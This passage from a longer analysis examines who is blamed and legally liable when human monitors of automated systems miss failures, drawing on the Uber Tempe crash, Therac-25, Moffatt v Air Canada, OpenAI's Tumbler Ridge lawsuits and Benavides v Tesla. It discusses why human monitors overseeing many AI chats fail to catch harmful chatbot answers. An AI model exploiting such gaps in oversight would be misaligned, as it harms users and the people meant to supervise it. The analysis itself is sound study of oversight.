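A company could reserve independent judgement for large or irreversible decisions, where avoiding an error is well worth a few minutes of someone's time. It could also have monitors judge a random sample of routine cases independently, to measure how often they change their minds once they see the machine's answer. A sample of 20 from the 1,000 outputs would probably contain none of the five faults, so it would help measure automation bias but not catch failures.

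## Why does blame fall on the monitor?

When most people in an experiment miss the same failure, researchers look for a fault in the task. After a real accident, there is usually only one monitor, and reporters, investigators and prosecutors ask what that person did wrong.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that automation moves much of the control over a task to machines and their designers but leaves responsibility with whoever is closest when something goes wrong. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the human operator.

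One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, so the wings stalled, or lost their lift. The stall warning made things worse because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. French investigators included the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, while American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

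Formal rules encourage blaming the monitor. In American aviation law, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it, however much of the flight the computers control. An autopilot also meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

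Elish acknowledges that operators don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. Newspapers blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident. Unlike the technicians, the operators in the other examples had some sign that something was wrong, but they lacked the information or the power to fix it.

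Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators get more blame than they deserve. The paper is about public perception, not legal liability, although Elish expects perception to influence liability.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was following a test route through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles an hour. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver. The car hit Herzberg and killed her, the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the driver's seat:

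| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
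| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer left |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber also had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

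Uber had added the one-second pause to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if hard braking could still prevent the collision. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the radars of the two systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

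The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop, so even an immediate alert would have come too late. To stop in time, the operator had to be watching the road already. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had played a television show throughout the 39-minute drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down to where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018) reports that Tempe police judged that she looked up only half a second before the crash, while the NTSB put it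 at about one second.

### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet simple enough for the driver to use alone, and removed the second person. Uber told the NTSB that this change allowed it to run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that some employees heard Uber wanted to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber says cost was not a factor. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, still used two people.

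The second person had mainly taken notes, but the NTSB points out that this person could also notice a hazard, and that their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. Operators told Wired that it was harder to resist their phones once they were alone. One of them, Adam Caplinger, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. When managers showed him the video, he saw that he had kept typing after the car moved off, which he didn't remember doing.

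Uber knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators doing so, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Managers usually checked the recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, so the real number was probably higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash, and the company had rewarded her for her performance at the end of 2017. Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second operator back in each car.

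Vasquez supervised only one car, far fewer systems than monitors oversee in chat centres and robotaxi fleets. This gave her enough time to prevent the crash, but nothing in the job ensured that she would use it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no manager who worked only on safety. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

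### Who faced charges

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a March 2019 letter, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County attorney, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but she gave no reasons. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

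In September 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also requires her to pay restitution for any economic loss to the victims. It leaves the offence "undesignated", so the court can later classify it as a felony or a misdemeanor.

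### A scapegoat, or a plain breach of duty?

Some critics see Vasquez as a scapegoat for a job that people can't do well. The website Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by emphasising in its analysis how badly people supervise self-driving cars, then concluding that Vasquez had caused the crash. Earlier tests support part of this argument. When Google had employees try out its cars on their commutes in 2013, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep, according to Wired, and Google ended the experiment within weeks. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times, and on the night of the crash the car prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds.

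*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. Uber had told operators to watch the road, where Herzberg was visible for several seconds. Expecting an instant response would have been unreasonable if their job had instead been to react to the car's alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The phone is the strongest evidence against Vasquez. A show began playing on it before the car had reached a public road, and complacency explains that less well than it explains a driver's eyes drifting from the road after many uneventful trips. Uber prohibited phone use, and a poster in its garage warned drivers about it.

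Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, accepted both readings in a statement attached to the investigators' report. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He wrote that Vasquez knew phones were forbidden, and attributed her behaviour to the 73 successful trips. He also accused Uber of complacency for deciding it could do without the second person because testing was going so well.

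Landsberg's view seems right to me in substance, and the evidence for it is good. Vasquez neglected a duty she could have carried out that night, and Uber relied on one unsupervised person to carry it out despite ample warning that people wouldn't.

Elish's term describes the aftermath of the crash better than the drive itself. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time to react, so she had control that the Therac-25 technicians lacked. But Uber decided how the car would brake, how many people would sit in it and how often anyone would check on them, and only she faced criminal charges.

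### Experiments on blame

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested how people who are eligible for jury service assign fault after a machine hands a task to a person. One set of experiments described a crash of a partly self-driving car, and the other described a racially biased bail decision that a person made with an algorithm's help. In both, participants put most of the fault on the person rather than on the machine, its developers or the company responsible for it. They did so even when the person had so little chance of succeeding that probably nobody could have met a reasonable standard of care.

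People don't seem to simply blame whoever had control last. When Avery tested a version in which one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. They also assigned more fault to those they saw as more capable of moral judgement, which may be why machines received little blame. This can't fully explain the bias, because developers and companies consist of people too. Teaching participants about the problems of handovers seemed to reduce the bias somewhat, but Avery calls for more research.

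Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), found a more limited bias. They described a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control, and varied which driver was a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Monitors are usually in the second situation, because they can miss a failure only after the machine has gone wrong.

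An AI's warning can also make a person's mistake look worse. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient. The share was 72.9 per cent if an AI had detected the bleed and 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. When jurors also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, the share fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. In a similar case about lung cancer, that information made much less difference.

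When most of a warning algorithm's alerts are false, a monitor who dismisses a real one has made an understandable mistake. But a juror who hears only about that alert may think the monitor ignored a clear warning.

None of these experiments appears to have told participants how many systems the person was overseeing. The scenarios involve a single car, scan or decision, so they can't show whether jurors would be more lenient towards a monitor overseeing 40 chats. Jurors might see the load as an excuse and shift the blame to the company that set it, or they might ignore it, as Avery's participants largely ignored how little chance the operator had. Researchers could test this by describing the same missed failure to several groups, changing only the number of systems, and asking each group to divide the blame between the monitor, the deployer and the developer.

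A transcript of one bad chat takes a minute to read, and the mistake is obvious to anyone who already knows it is there. The transcript doesn't show the 39 other chats the monitor was overseeing at the same time, so a court may not take workload into account unless the monitor's lawyer raises it.

### Why the evidence points to the monitor

Monitors often get blamed even when no one is looking for a scapegoat. Software usually records who approved an action and when, because companies need that information for audits. Cigna had a spreadsheet that listed cases by doctor, and in the Austin school bus case it was easy to establish that a remote agent had answered "No". These logs rarely include how many other requests were waiting or how long the monitor had been on shift.

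Broad job descriptions also put blame on the monitor. Uber's operators had to watch the road and the software, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, record unusual events and take over in an emergency. Under such a description, almost any crash that an alert driver could have prevented counts as the operator's failure. A deployer can easily write that "the monitor is responsible for stopping errors" and keep the same wording after doubling the number of systems.

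The design decisions are much harder to connect to an accident. Someone at Uber had to choose the one-second pause, the limit on braking and the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Each choice had a technical reason, and different people may have made these choices months apart. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who uses "the problem of many hands" to describe how difficult it becomes to hold any one person to account when many people contribute to a system.

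Video adds to the imbalance. Within days of the crash, television channels and websites were replaying the clip of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Viewers could see her mistake in a few seconds, but the NTSB took 20 months to publish its full account of Uber's mistakes. By then, Tempe's police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and Polk had ruled out charges against the company.

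Blaming the monitor is also convenient for a deployer, because it can retrain or dismiss one person within a day and keep the system running, whereas a fault in the design may force it to take every car off the road. To Uber's credit, it stopped all its tests after the crash. The changes it made before resuming them nine months later did far more to prevent another death than convicting Vasquez could. Uber put two people back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's own simulation, the newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

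### When is it fair to blame the monitor?

Monitors don't deserve blame for failures they could not see or stop, which is why the Therac-25 technicians deserved none. The same is true of failures they had no time to stop. If a mistaken refund goes out after 60 seconds while the monitor spends two minutes on another customer, the fault lies with whoever decided that one person could cover both chats.

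Cases in which the monitor did look are harder to judge. Even a careful monitor misses some failures. Most of these may be harmless, and one may ruin somebody. The monitor was equally careful with all of them, so punishing the monitor for the harmful one means punishing them for bad luck.

Comparing a monitor with others in the same job helps show whether the monitor is to blame. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. An employer who dismissed someone for the same mistake would probably hire a replacement who makes it too. If nine out of ten monitors catch a certain failure and one repeatedly misses it, the case for holding that person responsible is stronger, provided all ten had similar workloads.

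The weakness of this comparison is that a common habit can still be wrong. If half of Uber's operators had used their phones, that would have been damning for Uber, but each of them could still have put the phone away. It is therefore fairest to blame monitors for what they chose to do, not for missing a particular failure. By that standard, Vasquez deserved blame for using her phone, and would have deserved it for doing the same on the 72 earlier loops, even if nobody had been hurt.

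Time pressure is also a better excuse for missing an error than for claiming to have checked. A chat supervisor who overlooks one conversation among forty hasn't claimed to have checked it. Cigna's doctors were under pressure to be quick, but if ProPublica's account is accurate, they knew they hadn't opened the files, and by signing they told patients that a doctor had considered the case. A doctor who can't consider a case in the time allowed can refuse to sign, although they may lose their job.

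Blaming the monitor need not reduce the blame on anyone else. Uber's failure to check on its operators was just as serious whether Vasquez was watching television or the road, and it did not make her use of the phone any less her own choice. Some experiments ask people to divide a fixed amount of blame, which can hide this because blaming one party more means blaming another less.

The threat of punishment works poorly on lapses that people don't notice, such as Caplinger's typing, so it is a weak answer to the reasonable worry that monitors will stop trying if they can always blame the design of the job. Punishment also often comes very late. The grand jury indicted Vasquez two and a half years after the crash. The camera system that Uber installed afterwards alerts operators when they have looked away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, so operators can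 correct the habit before it hurts anyone.

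## Who is legally liable when a monitored system causes harm?

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot on its website. A software company built the chatbot, and a call-centre company employs the people who monitor it. A monitor is overseeing 40 chats at once. In one of them, a customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The chatbot says yes, although the combination can cause serious bleeding. No alert goes off, and the monitor never opens the chat. The customer starts taking ibuprofen and ends up in hospital a few days later.

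Whether the monitor deserves blame is a separate question from who has to pay. The customer could sue the monitor, the call-centre company, the pharmacy chain, the software company or all four. She can't sue the chatbot, because the law treats an AI system as property. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn that liability may therefore fall on the nearest person the law recognises, even if that person had little control.

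### The monitor

To win a negligence claim, the customer has to show that the monitor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. The harm is obvious, but duty, breach and causation are difficult to prove.

American and English law generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who takes on the task of protecting others can owe them a duty to do it carefully. Watching chats for dangerous answers is arguably such a task. The monitor's lawyer would reply that the monitor made promises only to the employer and never dealt with the customer.

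To decide whether a monitor breached their duty of care, a court asks what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. An impossible workload isn't a separate defence, but it affects what counts as reasonable. By the earlier estimate, a monitor can keep up with reading only about four chats at once, so one with 40 open would see at most a tenth of the messages. A reasonable monitor would probably have missed the message too. This excuse would be much weaker if the monitor had dismissed an alert or left the desk.

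In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the English Court of Appeal held a junior doctor to the standard of the post rather than that of a beginner. By that logic, a new monitor can't use inexperience as an excuse but can still cite the workload of 40 chats.

Causation is another problem for the customer. Civil courts ask whether careful conduct would, more likely than not, have prevented the harm. If even a careful monitor could read only a tenth of the messages, careful monitoring probably would not have prevented it.

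Injured people seldom sue an employee, because the employer has more money and is usually insured. The greater personal risks are prosecution and, for some monitors, the loss of a professional licence.

If the customer had died, a prosecutor would need to prove more than ordinary carelessness. American states typically require a gross deviation from reasonable care for negligent homicide, the charge the Uber safety driver originally faced. English law requires negligence so bad that it amounts to a crime.

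An overworked professional can still be convicted, though an employer's failings may reduce the disciplinary penalty. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor in Leicester, was treating a six-year-old boy who died of sepsis in 2011. She was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed test results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. A disciplinary tribunal took the hospital's failings into account and suspended her for a year. The doctors' regulator then persuaded the High Court to strike her off the medical register, but the Court of Appeal restored the suspension in 2018.

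Bawa-Garba was treating a patient directly, so a monitor who never opened a chat would be in a different legal position. But doctors and nurses who supervise medical chatbots could face similar proceedings before their regulators. An unlicensed call-centre worker can be dismissed, but has no regulator that could bar them from their occupation.

### Can the employer recover its losses from the monitor?

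If the call-centre company pays the customer $500,000, it may want the monitor to reimburse it. Whether the monitor has to do so depends heavily on where they work.

| | Rule | Likely result for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| California | The Labor Code makes employers cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. A separate section makes employees liable to the employer for a "culpable degree of negligence". | Pays nothing for an ordinary miss, but could be at risk after serious misconduct |
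| Germany | Labour courts excuse slight negligence, divide the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually make the employee pay all of it for gross negligence or intent. | Pays nothing or a share, depending on the degree of fault |
| England | In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords made a careless lorry driver reimburse his employer. | Could owe the full amount in theory, but rarely faces a claim |

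The German approach deals most directly with workload. When courts divide a loss between employer and employee, they consider how risky the work was, whether the employer could have insured against the loss, and what the employee earned. They can reduce the employee's share even after gross negligence if the damage is far out of proportion to the employee's pay. A company that assigned 40 chats to each monitor would have trouble persuading a German court that the monitor should bear much of the loss.

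English monitors depend more on custom for protection. After the *Lister* case, insurers agreed not to pursue employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. This agreement doesn't bind an employer that pays the claim itself.

The German and Californian rules entitle the monitor to have the employer pay, but they do not prevent the customer from suing the monitor. The entitlement is worth little if the employer is bankrupt. Self-employed monitors, such as gig workers paid per chat, may not have this protection.

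### The employer's own negligence

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The customer therefore does not have to investigate how the company ran its call centre. But an employee must have done something wrong. If the monitor acted reasonably while overseeing 40 chats, the company is not vicariously liable for the monitor's conduct.

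In Germany, an employer that has no contract with the victim can also escape liability for an employee's wrong by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully.

The customer can also argue that the company was itself negligent in how it staffed, trained and supervised its monitors. If a monitor says that 40 chats were too many to watch at once, that is evidence against the company, because it chose the workload.

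Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, analyses such choices with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose the company has five monitors on duty with 40 chats each, and the chatbot gives ten dangerous answers a year. Each dangerous answer causes $100,000 of harm unless somebody catches it. If the monitors read a tenth of the messages and recognise every dangerous answer they read, they catch one of the ten. Five more monitors would reduce the load to 20 chats each, so the monitors would read a fifth of the messages and catch two. If the extra monitors cost $250,000 a year, the company would not be negligent under Hand's formula for refusing to hire them, because they would prevent only another $100,000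 of harm.

Other precautions can look much more worthwhile. Suppose that having the chatbot pass every question about medicines to a pharmacist would have cost $200,000 a year and prevented seven more injuries. By not doing this, the company would have saved $200,000 and accepted $700,000 of harm. This comparison would also help the customer's case against the pharmacy chain, which probably decided what the chatbot could answer.

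The customer again has trouble proving causation. Even with 20 chats instead of 40, the monitor would have had only a one-in-five chance of reading the message. Under these assumptions, the chance rises above half only if the monitor has fewer than eight chats. The customer would therefore have to prove that a careful company would have assigned fewer than eight, which is much harder than proving that 40 was too many. The case would be easier if the software had flagged the chat and it had waited an hour behind other alerts, because the customer could use the company's own logs to show that another monitor would have reached it in time.

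Htin recognises that courts often can't put numbers into the formula for AI, and proposes duties they could check more easily. A deployer would be negligent if it assigned a person to oversee a system without designing the job around human abilities. The deployer would have to show when the AI was uncertain, train monitors for the AI's failures, and slow decisions down where monitors tend to approve by reflex. It would also have to report major failures and near misses to a central database, so that courts and companies could estimate P.

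These requirements are sensible, but a company could meet most of them on paper and still assign 40 chats to each monitor. The company's own test results would be more informative. If it had planted dangerous answers and found that monitors caught one in ten, a jury could conclude that it knew its safeguard didn't work. Emails in which staff complained about the workload could support a similar conclusion.

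In California, however, an employer may be able to keep such evidence from the jury. In *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), a case about a lorry driver, the state's Supreme Court ruled that an employer who accepts vicarious liability for an employee's negligence does not also have to defend a claim that it hired the employee carelessly. If courts applied this rule to staffing, a call-centre company could admit that its monitor was negligent and avoid a public examination of its staffing ratio. The customer would still be compensated, but the official record would attribute the harm to the monitor's mistake and not the company's.

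### The deployer and its chatbot's statements

The customer thought she was getting advice from the pharmacy chain. A Canadian case suggests that the chain would struggle to disown it.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly indicated that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay the difference, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

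In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, this required that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement through its chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of C$650.88.

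The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* doesn't bind other courts. In a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though probably the first of many. The decision's central point is still persuasive. A company chooses to answer customers through software, and it would be strange if it were less responsible for those answers than for what it prints in a leaflet.

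Moffatt's complaint was about the chatbot's accuracy, not about anyone who failed to catch the error. The pharmacy chain's customer could make the same argument, which would avoid the difficult question of what the monitor would have noticed. The chain might reply that it took reasonable care by paying for human monitors. It would then have to explain how one person could check 40 chats, so the ratio could count against the chain as well as the call-centre company.

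The chain might also point to a notice in the chat window that AI can make mistakes. The notice could reduce the damages if the customer should have checked the advice, but it probably wouldn't end the case. Tschider (2024) explains in *Humans Outside the Loop* that a defendant who claims someone accepted a risk typically has to show that the person knew of the danger, understood its extent and faced it voluntarily. A customer who asks whether two medicines are safe together doesn't know that the combination is dangerous.

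### When staff have already read the conversation

Courts may treat a company differently if its staff noticed a danger. Lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, could determine how much that matters.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself. About eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account for gun violence and attack planning, according to complaints described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). The complaints allege that a safety team reviewed the chats and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled it and only closed the account. She then opened another account. British Columbia's government makes a similar allegation in its own lawsuit, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming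 OpenAI In School Shooting*.

OpenAI says it decided at the time that the chats did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm. It disputes parts of the plaintiffs' version of who made the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the community for not reporting the account.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A fuller version of its arguments became public on 7 December. OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*).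 It also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI has made a similar argument in a Florida case over a 2025 university shooting, adding that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

The psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his doctors that he intended to. California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients seriously threaten. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 American states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 permit therapists to disclose threats, and four have no such rule.

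Lior supports a narrow version of the duty for AI companies and considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward, because software flagged the chats and people reviewed them. But she acknowledges that even trained therapists predict violence poorly, that chatbot users often name no victim, and that companies would report many harmless people. The last problem is severe because violence is rare. If 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users were planning an attack, reviewers who wrongly suspected only one in 10,000 of the others would report about 10,000 innocent people.

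A duty that depends on knowledge could also discourage companies from reviewing what their systems flag. Lior thinks courts would reject deliberate ignorance as a defense. She cites *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that Google did not restrict it before his son killed himself. If no employee ever read those flags, Google could argue that it knew less than OpenAI did. If courts accepted that argument, a company could reduce its liability by employing nobody to read its alerts.

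Part of this dispute doesn't arise in the pharmacy customer's case, because the chatbot's advice injured her directly, whereas OpenAI's critics want it held responsible partly for failing to stop a user's crime. But the OpenAI cases would become relevant if the monitor had spotted the answer about ibuprofen and a manager had decided not to contact her. The monitor would then have done the job, and the company could no longer claim that nobody knew about the answer.

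### The developer and the human check

The customer could claim that the chatbot was a defective product. American law recognises three kinds of defect: a dangerous design, a departure from the design during manufacture, and inadequate warnings.

Tschider expects all three to be hard to prove for AI. Courts may not regard software without a physical device as a product. A claim about design often requires the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design, which is hard when nobody can explain how the system reached its answer. Manufacturing defects are easier to prove because the victim doesn't have to show carelessness, but AI failures rarely come from faulty assembly.

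In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a judge let most of a family's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Such an early ruling allows a family to gather evidence but doesn't establish that the product was defective.

The software company would probably argue that, even if its chatbot was defective, the monitor was supposed to catch the error and broke the chain of causation by missing it. This argument is weak if the monitor's failure was foreseeable. A company that sells a chatbot for people to monitor should expect them to miss some messages, especially if its software displays 40 chats at once. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, also says that another person's failure to prevent harm generally does not excuse whoever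 caused the danger.

The *Restatement* makes an exception when the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to the other person, and the software company's lawyers would rely on it. They could reasonably argue that the chain had taken over responsibility if the contract prohibited it from using the chatbot for questions about medicines unless a pharmacist approved each answer, and the chain ignored this. Their argument would be much weaker if the contract merely required "appropriate human oversight" and the sales brochure promised that one person could watch dozens of chats.

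A company can assign safety tasks to a person in its contract or manual, then use that person's failure to limit its own liability. Tschider objects to this because monitors and users usually know least about how the system works and have no power to change it. If their failure lets everyone else escape liability, the injured person bears the loss. Tschider wants a statute that instead places duties on the people who design, test and govern AI systems, and lets injured people sue those who breach these duties.

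Htin wants to keep negligence law but shift the burden of proof. If an AI system caused unexplained harm, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Following a standard would cost developers less than it would cost every customer to check the system's work. But these standards mostly describe procedures. A developer could document every step and still sell software that nobody can monitor at the advertised ratio of systems to monitors, so a court should also ask whether anyone had tested the software with people monitoring it.

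### How a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla

A jury can hold both the person and the machine's maker liable. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

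Tesla had often won such cases. Its manual tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at all times, and Tschider attributes most of its victories to this requirement that a human correct the car's failures. Insurance Journal reports that in *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

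In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cap would reduce what Tesla owes from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in its own filing that the verdict would force manufacturers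 to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to its page on the case, *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026). The appeal was still pending when the Chamber last updated that page.

The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee had stopped watching the road to look for a phone. The pharmacy's monitor did nothing comparable, so the software company would have a harder time putting all the fault on the monitor, although one verdict under appeal can't establish how juries generally divide fault. The jury also heard evidence about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. A jury in the pharmacy case could compare what the developer told buyers about supervision ratios with what monitors could do.

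When fault is split, the amount an injured person can collect depends on local law. Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation. If a jury there put 60 per cent of the fault on the call-centre company and 40 per cent on the software company, and the call-centre company was bankrupt, the customer would lose most of her compensation. In England, she could usually collect the full amount from the software company, which would then have to pursue the call-centre company for its share.

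### The EU's new product rules

The European Union has revised its product liability law in ways that make it harder for a developer to avoid liability by blaming the human monitor. The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into their national laws, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to cover older products.

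The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. Htin also highlights a presumption that helps victims when AI is too complex for them to explain how it caused the harm. The victim must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company can rebut the presumption.

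For a monitored chatbot, the provision on third parties may be the most important. Someone else's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, even if it contributed to the harm. If the chatbot was defective, the software company would owe the pharmacy customer full compensation even if the monitor had been careless, but it could try to recover part of the money from the call-centre company. If the pharmacy chain sold the chatbot's service under its own name and presented itself as the maker, it could count as a manufacturer too.

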